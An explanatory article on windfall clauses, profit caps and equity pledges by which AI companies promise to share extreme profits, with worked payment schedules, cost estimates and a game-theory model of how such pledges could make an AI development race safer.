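# Windfall clauses and profit caps: AI companies' promises to share extreme wealth

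## What is a windfall clause, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A windfall clause is a contract in which an artificial intelligence (AI) company commits to donate part of its profits if they ever become extremely large. A related device, the profit cap, limits what a company's investors may earn and sends the rest to a charity. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted a profit cap in 2019 and removed it in 2025. Both devices are meant to address the possibility that AI will make a few companies and their owners richer than any before.

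The windfall clause is meant for a single company whose annual profit from AI exceeds 1% of the world's economic output. World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so that profit would be more than $1 trillion. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the report that worked the idea out in detail, found no company in history that had reached this level. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% of world output that year.

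Companies already give to charity, but on a much smaller scale. A typical company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, donates roughly 1% of its profits. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave $446.7 million in cash. At the typical rate, a company with $1 trillion in profit would donate $10 billion and keep $990 billion for taxes, reinvestment and shareholders. Its managers, who answer to investors, would also decide each year's gift after seeing the profit. Companies are "primarily vehicles for generating returns to investors", the report's lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020). Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, use 10% of taxable income as a guide to how large a corporate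 gift can reasonably be.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe a company that tried to share a windfall after earning it. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits on uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare in the colony. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the episode as a precedent for corporate sharing, but it is at least as good an argument for settling the terms beforehand.

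### From Bostrom's suggestion to a draft contract

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "windfall clause" in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop such machines only for the benefit of all humanity, and offered the windfall clause as one way for a company to honour it. Profits up to a very high ceiling, a trillion dollars a year in his illustration, would go to shareholders and other claimants as usual. Profits above the ceiling would be shared equally among all of humanity. Bostrom expected the promise to cost a company almost nothing, because any given company was very unlikely to reach the ceiling, and he thought that voluntary promises might later develop into laws and treaties. He added that the guarantee would have value only insofar as people could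 trust the companies that gave it.

Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, liked the idea but did little with it for some years. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that the obstacle was fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors to act in the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. Nobody was sure whether directors could promise to give away a fortune without breaching it. O'Keefe took up the question as an intern in the summer of 2018 and concluded that they could. A short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), came out first, followed in January 2020 by the full report by O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe. By then O'Keefe worked at OpenAI, which helped fund the report.

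"The Windfall Clause" revised Bostrom's sketch. Bostrom's company would hand over all profit above the ceiling. The paper instead proposed a share that rises with profit but leaves the company a reason to keep earning. It also left the method of distribution open instead of requiring an equal split among all people. Most importantly, it tried to replace trust in a company's good intentions with a contract.

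### The parts of the definition

O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause in force before any individual company has a serious prospect of windfall profits. Promising to share profits that will probably never arrive has a low expected cost, which rises as the profits become more likely. They also expect negotiations to produce better terms if they take place before anyone has become vastly richer than everyone else.

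The promise is binding, unlike the statements of ethical principle that many AI companies had published by 2020. It is a contract between the company, called the signatory, and a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. As a party to the contract, the distributor has standing to demand payment.

The clause applies only to extreme profits, which O'Keefe and colleagues compare with gross world product (GWP) because a sum that looks enormous today might look ordinary in a world economy several times as large. GWP is the sum of every country's gross domestic product, the usual measure of what an economy produces in a year. Profit here means income before income tax, which is what remains of a company's sales after it has paid wages, suppliers, interest and its other costs. At a profit margin of 20%, a company would need sales equal to 5% of GWP to reach the threshold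 of 1% of GWP.

That threshold is a convention, and O'Keefe and colleagues call it "indicative". In their shorter paper, they instead define a windfall by its cause, as profits that a company could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The percentage works better in a contract, because accountants can settle whether a profit passed 1% of GWP but could argue for years about whether a breakthrough was transformative. However, a simple percentage counts all of a company's profit, including any unrelated to AI.

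Finally, the company donates the money for broad benefit. In the shorter paper, this roughly means that the money should help humanity in general, with particular attention to any harm from the AI that earned it. In the full report, the default area for spending is the whole world. The clause transfers only money, so the company keeps control of the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they largely avoided the question of who should control advanced AI.

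### The public motives

AI could displace workers, as earlier machines did. People kept finding new uses for human labour then, and whether they will do so again depends on how easily businesses can substitute AI for people, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Wages rise as automation spreads if this elasticity is below 1, because human work complements the machines. If it is above 1, businesses switch to machines and the share of income that goes to wages falls. In the extreme case, people become unemployable because a machine outperforms them at any job they could retrain for. Poorer countries could lose the advantage of cheap labour, and with it a common route out of poverty.

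Money from the clause would then act as a kind of "unemployability insurance". It could fund retraining, or socially useful activity that the market does not pay for. O'Keefe and colleagues think a nontrivial chance of mass unemployment is reason enough to prepare, though they do not predict it. In 2020 they relied on a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. More recent warnings concern a much nearer future. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

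AI could concentrate wealth even if nearly everyone keeps a job. When machines do more of the work, more of a company's income goes to its owners and less to wages, and a small part of the population owns most of the shares. AI may also favour very large companies. Software is expensive to build and cheap to copy, and if a system can apply what it learned in one field to another, a company with data from both has an advantage over a company with data from one. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore think a handful of companies could come to dominate the industry worldwide. They also give reasons for doubt. Algorithms may come to need less data, or skills may not transfer well between fields, which would produce separate monopolies in separate industries. Economists had not reached a consensus.

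People object to such concentration partly because an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and partly because great wealth brings political influence. Amodei made a similar argument in January 2026, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". According to Fortune, he noted that Elon Musk's fortune of nearly $700 billion already exceeded John D. Rockefeller's at the height of the Gilded Age, and that most of AI's economic effect was still to come.

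A windfall clause is meant partly to make the transition to advanced AI less turbulent. Institutions take years to adapt, and governments under pressure may rush through bad rules. If people know in advance that they will share in the gains, they have less reason to support drastic measures. O'Keefe made the same point about countries, telling the Future of Life Institute that a state that expects to lose its industries and gain nothing from AI is more likely to do something destabilizing.

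This is probably the weakest of the arguments, because the clause pays out only if one company grows extremely large. Competition might push prices down so far that AI replaces millions of workers while no company's profits come near 1% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that the clause may cover only a small portion of the expected turbulence.

**Norms for AI companies.** By 2020 critics were dismissing many corporate ethics statements as "ethics washing". A contract gives outsiders something to check, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a costly signal, one that an insincere company would be reluctant to copy. But they also argue that companies can afford to sign because a windfall is so improbable, and a promise that costs almost nothing is a poor test of sincerity. Signing would reveal more about a company with a real chance of a windfall,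 though that company also has more reason to refuse.

O'Keefe and his coauthors were cautious about their proposal. They wrote that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted", but thought it promising enough to investigate further. They said the clause might not be worth pursuing if careful analysis showed that it unavoidably created perverse incentives. They supported public solutions, including taxation, and did not offer the clause as a substitute. When the podcast host asked O'Keefe why the world needs a windfall clause, he answered that he would not say it does, only that the clause might be one mechanism that helps.

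### Four forms of commitment

Discussions of AI wealth often run together four promises that take money from different people at different moments.

| Form | Who gives | What triggers the gift | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of profits (windfall clause) | The company, and so all its shareholders | Yearly profit above a set fraction of GWP | A distributor, for broad public benefit |
| Cap on investors' returns (profit cap) | Investors, who forgo everything above the cap | An investor's total return reaches a set multiple of the sum invested | A nonprofit |
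| Equity pledge | The company, usually at the expense of existing shareholders | The pledge itself, or a later milestone such as a rise in the company's value | A fund or foundation that holds the shares |
| Founder's personal pledge | The founder | The founder's own timetable, often a sale of shares | Charities that the founder chooses |

A company that promises a share of its profits owes money only if it reports a profit. If it spends its revenue on research and expansion, it may owe nothing in a given year, even if it has become very valuable.

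A cap limits each investor's return, regardless of the size of the world economy. OpenAI set the cap for its first round of investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Whatever remained after investors had collected their capped returns was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. A low cap can take effect while a company is still far too small to trigger a windfall clause, and a high one may never take effect. O'Keefe and colleagues list the cap as a possible variant of their own scheme and see an advantage in taking directly from the few shareholders who would otherwise collect the fortune.

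An equity pledge promises part of the company itself. Each share entitles its holder to a portion of any dividends and of the price if somebody buys the company. Suppose a company has 100 shares and creates five more for a charity. The charity now owns 5 of 105 shares, or about 4.8%. The new shares dilute existing stakes, so a person who held one share now owns about 0.95% of the company instead of 1%. The charity's shares have value even in years without profit. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that it wholly owns, so the public benefits only when the fund gives something away. An equity pledge can also depend on a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could promise to issue shares to a nonprofit once the company's profits or market value pass a certain level.

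A founder's pledge binds at most one person, and often it isn't legally binding at all. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates launched with Warren Buffett, promise to donate more than half their wealth, but the promise is nonbinding. The Founders Pledge legally binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Such percentages are far larger than those in an equity pledge, but they apply only to the founder's own wealth, not to the whole company. A founder who owns 2% of a company and gives away 80% of that stake gives away 1.6% of the company, and the other shareholders give up nothing.

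Nonprofit control and public benefit corporation status often appear alongside these promises and are easy to mistake for them. A nonprofit has no owners who can collect its profits, and it controls a company when it has the final say over it, for instance by choosing its directors. Control by itself brings the nonprofit no money. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI's main business took this form in October 2025 and must, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, advance its mission and consider the interests of everyone it affects. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, as Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) noted. The law doesn't limit what investors in such a company may earn, and its directors can meet their duty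 without donating any particular sum.

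## How much would a company owe, and when?

A windfall clause needs a rule that sets how much a company owes based on its yearly profit. O'Keefe and colleagues call this rule the windfall function. They sketched one version as a proof of concept and said the ideal function might look very different. Their version works like an income tax with brackets, where a company pays a low rate on the lower part of its profit and higher rates only on the parts that fall into higher brackets.

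Let p be a company's pre-tax profit for the year as a percentage of GWP, and let W(p) be what the company owes, also as a percentage of GWP.

| Profit, p (% of GWP) | Rate on profit inside the bracket | Total owed, W(p) (% of GWP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (p − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.20 × (p − 1) |
| 10 to 100 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.50 × (p − 10) |

The numbers 0.009 and 1.809 are what the company owes on its profit in the lower brackets.

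The 1% rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already donates. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate, so a company far into that bracket pays something like a second corporate income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to imagine any company reaching the 50% bracket. A company with a 20% profit margin would need sales equal to half of gross world product to get there, and they argue that a company of that size would have few competitors to worry about.

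### Three worked cases

Suppose a company's profit equals 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9% (0.009% of GWP) and 20% of the remaining 1% (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, or about 10% of the company's profit. GWP in 2026 will be about $126.3 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The company would then earn about $2.53 trillion and owe about $264 billion.

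A company whose profit equals 10% of GWP owes the same 0.009% of GWP plus 20% of the next nine percentage points, for a total of 1.809% of GWP. In the 2026 economy, that would be $2.28 trillion of a $12.6 trillion profit, or about 18%.

O'Keefe and colleagues also work through an example in dollars, with a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060. They chose the profit for ease of illustration and took their forecast of GWP, $268 trillion, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. All the sums are in 2010 dollars. The company owes:

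- nothing on its first $268 billion of profit;
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion;
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion.

The total payment is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the profit. About 95% of the payment comes from the 20% bracket, so the size of a large payment depends mainly on where that bracket starts.

### What companies would owe now

O'Keefe and colleagues found that only one company, the state-owned oil producer Saudi Aramco, made a profit above 0.1% of GWP in 2018. The chip designer NVIDIA has since passed that level too. NVIDIA (2026) reported a pre-tax profit of $141.5 billion for the fiscal year that ended on January 25, 2026, or about 0.12% of 2025 GWP ($118.2 trillion). If NVIDIA had signed a windfall clause with this function, it would have owed 1% of the $23.3 billion above the 0.1% threshold, or $233 million.

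That is 0.16% of NVIDIA's profit, far less than the 1% that large American companies typically give away. In the same year, it returned $41.1 billion to its shareholders through dividends and share buybacks.

NVIDIA's profits have grown quickly since then. In November, it reported an operating profit, which excludes interest, investment gains and taxes, of $77.5 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from $63.7 billion the quarter before. Together, those two quarters' profits exceed 0.1% of the world output the IMF projects for all of 2026. If NVIDIA earned the October quarter's profit four times over in a year, it would make $310 billion, or about 0.25% of GWP, and owe $1.8 billion.

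The same schedule would apply to Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple, OpenAI or Anthropic. With world output at its 2026 level, each would owe nothing on its first $126 billion of pre-tax profit and 1% of any profit between that and $1.26 trillion.

| Pre-tax profit | Amount owed at 2026 GWP | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $150 billion | $237 million | 0.16% |
| $200 billion | $737 million | 0.37% |
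| $500 billion | $3.7 billion | 0.75% |
| $1 trillion | $8.7 billion | 0.87% |
| $2 trillion | $159 billion | 7.9% |
| $5 trillion | $759 billion | 15.2% |

A company could therefore become several times as profitable as NVIDIA was in early 2026 and still give away a smaller share of its profit than an ordinary large company does. The function raises large sums only when a company's profit exceeds 1% of gross world product (GWP).

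### Testing the function against six criteria

O'Keefe and colleagues want a windfall function to meet six criteria: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness. They think the function they sketch at least roughly meets all six, but the case is much stronger for some criteria than for others.

**Transparency** means that outsiders can easily check whether a company has paid what it owes. Most people know how tax brackets work, and clear terms are easier to enforce in court. The profit figure would come from the company's consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of a parent company and its subsidiaries. The GWP figure would come from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank.

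The amount owed depends heavily on which GWP figure the contract uses. Economists can add up national economies at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. For 2026, the IMF projects $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity. The company in the 2% example, with a profit of $2.53 trillion, would owe $264 billion at market rates but only $80 billion at purchasing power parity. NVIDIA would have owed nothing under either measure for its last full fiscal year. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that people could argue about the true GWP, but expect careful drafting to prevent most disputes. The drafters would have to choose the measure before anyone knew whom it would favour.

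**Scale-sensitivity** requires the amount owed to depend on the size of the world economy, so the function measures profit as a share of GWP. If AI made the world economy of 2060 twice as big as forecast, a company with $5 trillion in profit would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion, because its profit would be less than 1% of GWP. This makes sense if the concern is one company's power relative to everyone else, but less so if the concern is people who lose their jobs, since a larger economy doesn't by itself give them an income.

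That bears on **adequacy**, the requirement that payments be large enough to match the problems that motivate the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues rightly say that $488 billion could do a lot of good. But the $264 billion from the 2% example comes to about $33 a year for each of the world's roughly eight billion people. A distributor could achieve a great deal by concentrating that money on the poorest, but it could not replace wages if AI put a large part of the world out of work. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that governments and others would have to do much of the job.

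The 1% bracket is meant to secure **pre-windfall commitment**. A company makes small payments well before it earns a windfall, which gets its managers used to paying and gives the distributor a reason to set up its procedures while little money is at stake. A company that has paid for years will also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these early payments may put some companies off signing.

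They also think a company is unlikely to go quickly from owing nothing to earning a windfall, so it should have years of practice. NVIDIA's figures make this less certain. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its pre-tax profit was $84 billion, about 0.075% of GWP, and it would have owed nothing. Its operating profit in the October 2026 quarter was 115% higher than a year before. If that growth continued, which it may well not, NVIDIA's operating profit would rise from an annual rate of $310 billion to 1% of GWP in about two years. The practice period would then have lasted perhaps three years in all.

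**Incentive alignment** means that a company should always be better off earning more. Bostrom's original sketch failed here because a company would have kept nothing above the ceiling. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' function, the company keeps at least half of every additional dollar before tax. The brackets also prevent a sudden jump in what a company owes. If a company instead owed 20% of its entire profit once it passed 1% of GWP, the dollar that took it past that threshold in 2026 would raise its bill from $11 billion to $253 billion, and its managers would try hard to avoid earning it. With brackets, the same dollar adds 20 cents to the bill.

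The total bill rises smoothly, but the reward for removing a dollar of profit jumps from 1 cent to 20 cents when profits reach 1% of GWP. A company just below that threshold gains almost nothing by shrinking its reported profit, while one well above it can save billions. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that there should be no point at which the incentive to hold profits down suddenly increases.

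Taxes further reduce what a company keeps. If income tax took another 20% of profit and the company could not deduct its donation, it would keep 60 cents of each additional dollar in the 20% bracket and 30 cents in the 50% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that American law lets companies deduct gifts only up to 10% of taxable income. Under their function, a company would owe more than 10% of its profit once that profit passed about 1.9% of GWP. In a shorter paper, they suggest that a contract could reduce a company's obligation if taxes and the clause together took too much.

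**Competitiveness** requires that a signatory not fall behind rivals that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that any company earning more than 1% of GWP is already extremely successful and would still have vast sums to invest. That answer is reasonable for a company far ahead of the field, but weaker if two companies each earn 2% of GWP and only one has signed. The signatory would give away $264 billion a year, more than NVIDIA's data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion in its last full fiscal year. Its rival could spend the same amount on computing power. The function therefore works best if all the leading companies sign, or if one company is already far ahead.

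### What the promise costs before any windfall

A company deciding whether to sign doesn't know whether it will ever owe anything, but it can estimate an expected cost, which is the cost if the windfall happens multiplied by the probability that it does. The company also discounts the payments because they would come far in the future. A dollar due in 40 years costs much less than a dollar due today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime.

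In their shorter paper, O’Keefe and colleagues apply this to the $5 trillion example. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning that profit by 2060 and that, if it does, it will owe $488.12 billion every year forever. They discount at about 10% a year, the approximate return that investors expected from internet software companies. The formula is:

expected cost today = q × (C ÷ r) ÷ (1 + r)^n

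Here q is the probability of the windfall, C the yearly payment, r the discount rate and n the number of years until the windfall. Dividing C by r gives the value, when the windfall arrives, of paying C every year forever. Dividing that by (1 + r)^n gives its value today.

O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost at $64.9 billion if the windfall is certain, and the expected cost at $649 million if it has a 1% chance of happening. A discount rate of exactly 10% over 41 years gives $98 billion and $980 million. Their figures fit a rate of about 10.9%, so they probably rounded it for print. The difference does not change their argument, but the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5%, the expected cost would be $13.2 billion.

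"The Windfall Clause" notes that $649 million is only about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. This comparison understates how cheap the promise looked in 2019, because Gilead's gift was for one year, whereas the $649 million covers every payment the company might ever make. Spread over time at a 10% return, it amounts to about $65 million a year.

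The result changes a lot under different assumptions. The table below uses a rate of exactly 10% and keeps the yearly payment at $488.12 billion.

| Chance of the windfall | Signs in 2019, windfall in 2060 | Signs in 2019, windfall in 2035 | Signs in 2026, windfall in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.98 billion | $10.6 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | $9.8 billion | $106 billion | $207 billion |

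Raising the probability of a windfall from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected cost by ten, and moving the windfall from 2060 to 2035 multiplies it by about eleven. A company that signs in 2026 and estimates a 10% chance of a windfall by 2035 takes on an expected cost of $207 billion, more than NVIDIA's pre-tax profit in its last full fiscal year. This figure may be too low, because $5 trillion would probably be a larger share of the smaller 2035 economy, which would put more of it in the 20% bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues also assume that the payments never grow. If the payments grew by 3% a year, every figure in the table would be 43% higher.

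A company with better prospects also has more to gain. In each of these cases, the clause takes just under 10% of the expected windfall, so the promise remains affordable. But it is no longer nearly free, and its low cost was much of the case for signing in 2020. The strength of that case now depends on the company. For one with no serious prospect of a windfall, the cost is still tiny, but its signature is also unlikely ever to produce any money.

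### The weakness of profit as a measure

A company has a good deal of control over its costs, and so over its profit. Research spending reduces profit immediately. NVIDIA spent $18.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2026 and counted all of it as an expense. If it had spent another $23.3 billion, it would have owed nothing under the function.

Spending on equipment reduces profit more gradually, because accountants spread the cost over the years a company uses the equipment. A company that buys $100 billion of computers and expects to use them for five years deducts about $20 billion a year from its profit.

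O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies might make unnecessary investments to hold their profits down. Wasting money would be a poor strategy under their function, since a company in the 20% bracket would lose a dollar to save 20 cents. The more likely problem is spending that the company has good reasons for anyway. For that company, the clause makes every such project 20% cheaper, and if it always finds something worth building, it might postpone a windfall for decades without doing anything dishonest. Meanwhile, it would keep growing in size and influence, and its shareholders could become very rich by selling shares at a rising price.

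Low prices have a similar effect. A company that sells AI cheaply, perhaps to win customers from a rival, passes much of the gain to its customers and reports little profit. This may be good for the world, and it spreads benefits without a distributor. But the gains go to the people and businesses that buy AI, who may not be the ones it has harmed. The clause also yields little if many companies share the gains.

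Profit can also be misleadingly high. About $8.9 billion of NVIDIA's pre-tax profit came from gains on its stakes in other companies, which would have accounted for $89 million of the $233 million it would have owed. The sketched function also treats each year separately. Suppose a company earns 2% of GWP in one year and loses 1% in the next. It would owe 0.209% of GWP for the first year, or $264 billion in the 2026 economy, and get nothing back for the second. If it had earned the same total evenly, at 0.5% a year, it would have owed about $10 billion over the two years. A contract could fix this by averaging profits across years or by letting companies subtract earlier losses, as tax systems often do. But a developer with large past losses might then pay nothing for years after it became profitable.

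### Other ways to set the amount

O'Keefe and colleagues list several variants of their function. The simplest is to change the brackets or replace them with a rate that rises smoothly. If the rate rose in a straight line from 0% at 0.1% of GWP to 50% at 10%, there would be no jump at 1% of GWP, and so no sudden increase there in the incentive to hide profit. But a company earning 2% of GWP would owe 0.091% of GWP, less than half of what it would owe with brackets, while one earning 10% would owe 2.475% instead of 1.809%. A steeper curve could make up the loss at the lower end. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that outsiders would find a smooth rate harder to follow.

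In another variant, a company with a higher chance of a windfall when it signs would promise a smaller share of it, so that all signatories bore a similar expected cost. In the 2060 example, a company with a 1% chance would owe $488 billion a year, and one with a 10% chance would owe $49 billion. This might persuade the leading companies to sign, but it would collect the least from those most likely to have the money. It would also give every company a reason to exaggerate its chances before signing.

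O'Keefe and colleagues call one variant especially promising, which is to base payments on market capitalization, the total price of a company's shares, instead of profit. Managers can lower reported profit by investing more, but they can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. Share prices also reflect the profits investors expect in later years, so a company that reinvests everything could still reach the threshold. But a company might owe money in a year when it has no profit to pay it from, and share prices can drop sharply soon after a payment falls due.

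A company could avoid a shortage of cash by paying in shares once its profit or market value passes a set level. The nonprofit would then receive its portion of all later dividends, so the company would not have to calculate a new bill each year. Reinvestment would also harm the nonprofit less, because money the company spends well raises the value of all its shares, including the nonprofit's.

A company could arrange this in advance with contingent convertible bonds, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares only after a specified event. The nonprofit would hold the bonds from the day the company signed and convert them when the company earned windfall profits. But a company that kept its profits low would also prevent the conversion. The contract would have to set the number of shares at the start, before anyone knew how large the windfall would be.

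## Why would a company sign, and would signing make AI competition safer?

No law requires a company to accept a windfall clause, so its managers would have to believe that signing is good for the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signing could improve a company's reputation, help it hire and protect it from hostile governments. These benefits would begin soon after signing, while the large payments would come much later, if at all.

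Companies often justify charitable giving by the goodwill it earns. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies that found a positive correlation between spending on social responsibility and financial performance. They describe a "virtuous cycle", in which a good reputation raises profits and higher profits pay for more good works. But if profits also pay for the giving, a company can't tell from the correlation how much it would gain by giving more. The gain should be greatest for well-known companies that sell directly to the public, which describes OpenAI better than NVIDIA.

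The argument about hiring is more specific to AI. Leading researchers are scarce and expensive, and employees of Google and Microsoft have protested against uses of AI they considered wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues infer that many researchers would rather work for a responsible company. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. A gap that large probably reflects other differences too, and a single pledge might do little to change a company's reputation.

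A company that earned more than 1% of GWP while many people lost their jobs would also be an obvious target for special taxes or nationalization. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that managers should compare signing with that future rather than one in which governments leave them alone. If the company would lose the money anyway, signing would at least earn it credit for giving the money away. The clause might also discourage foreign governments from seizing the company's local operations, because the company would have promised to share its profits with the whole world, and other countries that expected to benefit would object.

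However, a company would find it hard to secure this protection only for itself. A windfall tax would probably apply to a whole industry, so rivals that had promised nothing would also benefit from the goodwill a signatory earned. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that if governments did tax a windfall, an appropriate tax could replace the company's payments, which would save it from paying twice.

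### Why the timing matters

O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that "the clock is ticking", because a company becomes less willing to sign as its prospects improve. They also argued that a signature should count as evidence against a coming windfall, because directors have a duty to shareholders and would refuse a promise they expected to be expensive. They meant this to reassure companies that signing would not look like a boast, but it also implies that a voluntary clause will mostly attract companies that never have to pay.

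The AI boom of 2025 and 2026 has made this problem more serious because a windfall may no longer be decades away. Under 2019 assumptions, the clause cost the equivalent of about $65 million a year, which a large AI company might have recovered through slightly lower pay and slightly higher sales. For a company that signs in 2026 and sees a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2035, the clause would cost the equivalent of about $20.7 billion a year. That is more than the $18.5 billion NVIDIA spent on all research and development in its last full fiscal year, so no realistic saving on researchers' pay would cover it.

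A company might still sign to lower its risk of taxation or expropriation. A profit of $5 trillion a year would attract proposals to take far more than the 10% that the clause would collect, and the AI boom has made such proposals easier to imagine. For a company with a serious chance of a windfall, the case for signing now rests mainly on this political benefit, and it is reasonable only if the company believes its promise would change what governments do.

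### Would investors go elsewhere?

If two AI companies have the same prospects but one has promised to donate 10% of any windfall, each of its shares is worth 10% less to an investor who is betting on the windfall. That company must therefore offer about 11% more shares to raise the same money. Because AI companies need enormous sums for computing power, this disadvantage could help a less public-spirited rival win. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the concern is valid.

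Under one proposal, the company could protect new investors by paying the distributor in shares and selling the investors preferred shares, which would have a stronger claim on windfall profits. The clause would then cost new investors little or nothing, and the existing owners would bear the cost. The company might have to amend its charter to create the new class of shares.

Exempting shares sold after signing would make it easier to raise money, but it could also remove most of the clause's value, because a company that needs more outside money would end up promising less of its profit. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares when it signs and later sells 300 exempt ones. If each share earns the same, the clause applies to only a quarter of the profit, and a 20% rate collects 5% of the total.

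If every serious competitor signed, investors could not avoid the clause by backing a rival, and signing would not put a company at a disadvantage. This is the situation in which the clause might make AI development safer.

### How the race works

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study this possibility. They extended a model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In it, companies compete to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most important aspects of life irreversibly. The race works as follows:

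1. Each company has a capability, c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It can be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every level equally likely.
2. Each company chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. This is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster if the company wins.
3. Being careful takes time, so a company's score is c − s. The company with the highest score wins.
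4. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − e.

Enmity (e) measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At e = 0, the company doesn't mind losing, and at e = 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high without personal hostility, for example in a market where the winner takes nearly everything.

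Suppose two companies have an enmity of 0.5 and both know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chooses full safety, its rival can choose a safety of 0.75 and finish first. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it loses to a perfectly safe winner. The leader therefore has to cut its safety until the rival has nothing to gain by overtaking it.

That happens when the leader's safety is 0.4. To win, the rival would have to cut its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of about 0.2. If it loses, it has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and getting 0.5, so its expected payoff is also 0.2. Neither company can do better by changing its choice alone, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Both would be better off if the leader could be perfectly safe without losing its lead.

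In general, the leader's safety is:

s = lead ÷ e

If the result is more than 1, the leader chooses full safety. A larger lead gives the leader more time to be careful, and higher enmity makes the rival more willing to take risks.

### What the clause changes

Bova and colleagues add a promise that the winner will donate a share, t, of the prize. They also add a second kind of enmity, donation enmity (d), which measures how much a company dislikes the causes that receive the money. At d = 0, a donated dollar is worth as much to the company as a dollar of its own winnings. At d = 1, the donation is as bad as a disaster.

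If there is no disaster, the payoffs become:

winner: 1 − t × d

loser: (1 − t) × (1 − e) + t × (1 − d)

A company values the donated money equally whether it or its rival gives it away, so the companies compete only for what the winner keeps. If winning is worth e more than losing when nothing is donated, then it is worth (1 − t) × e more when the winner must donate a share t. If the winner must donate half, that difference halves, and both companies have less reason to cut corners.

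A company that dislikes the causes also has less to lose from a disaster, which partly offsets this benefit. The combined effect is to replace the original enmity with a lower one:

effective enmity = (1 − t) × e ÷ (1 − t × d)

Suppose the two companies pledge half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.2. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader can choose a safety level of 0.72, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. The table shows what happens at other levels, with the leader still 0.2 ahead.

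| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 56% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader gains from pledging 65% because the pledge more than doubles the chance that there will be any prize to collect. A larger pledge would cost the leader more money without improving safety.

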